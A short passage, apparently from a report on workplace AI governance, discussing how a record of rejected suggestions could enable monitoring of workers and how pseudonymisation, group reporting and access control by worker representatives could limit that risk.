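Collecting all this also gives the company a tool for monitoring workers, because the register shows who rejected which suggestion. The courier app stayed out of the high-risk category partly because it had no such tool. A company can reduce the risk of monitoring by removing names from the records, reporting results for groups and keeping the files away from the managers who set pay. It would still need a way to trace an individual case when a worker or customer disputes it. Worker representatives could control access to the names, as the works agreements at Deutsche Telekom limit who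 sees individual results.
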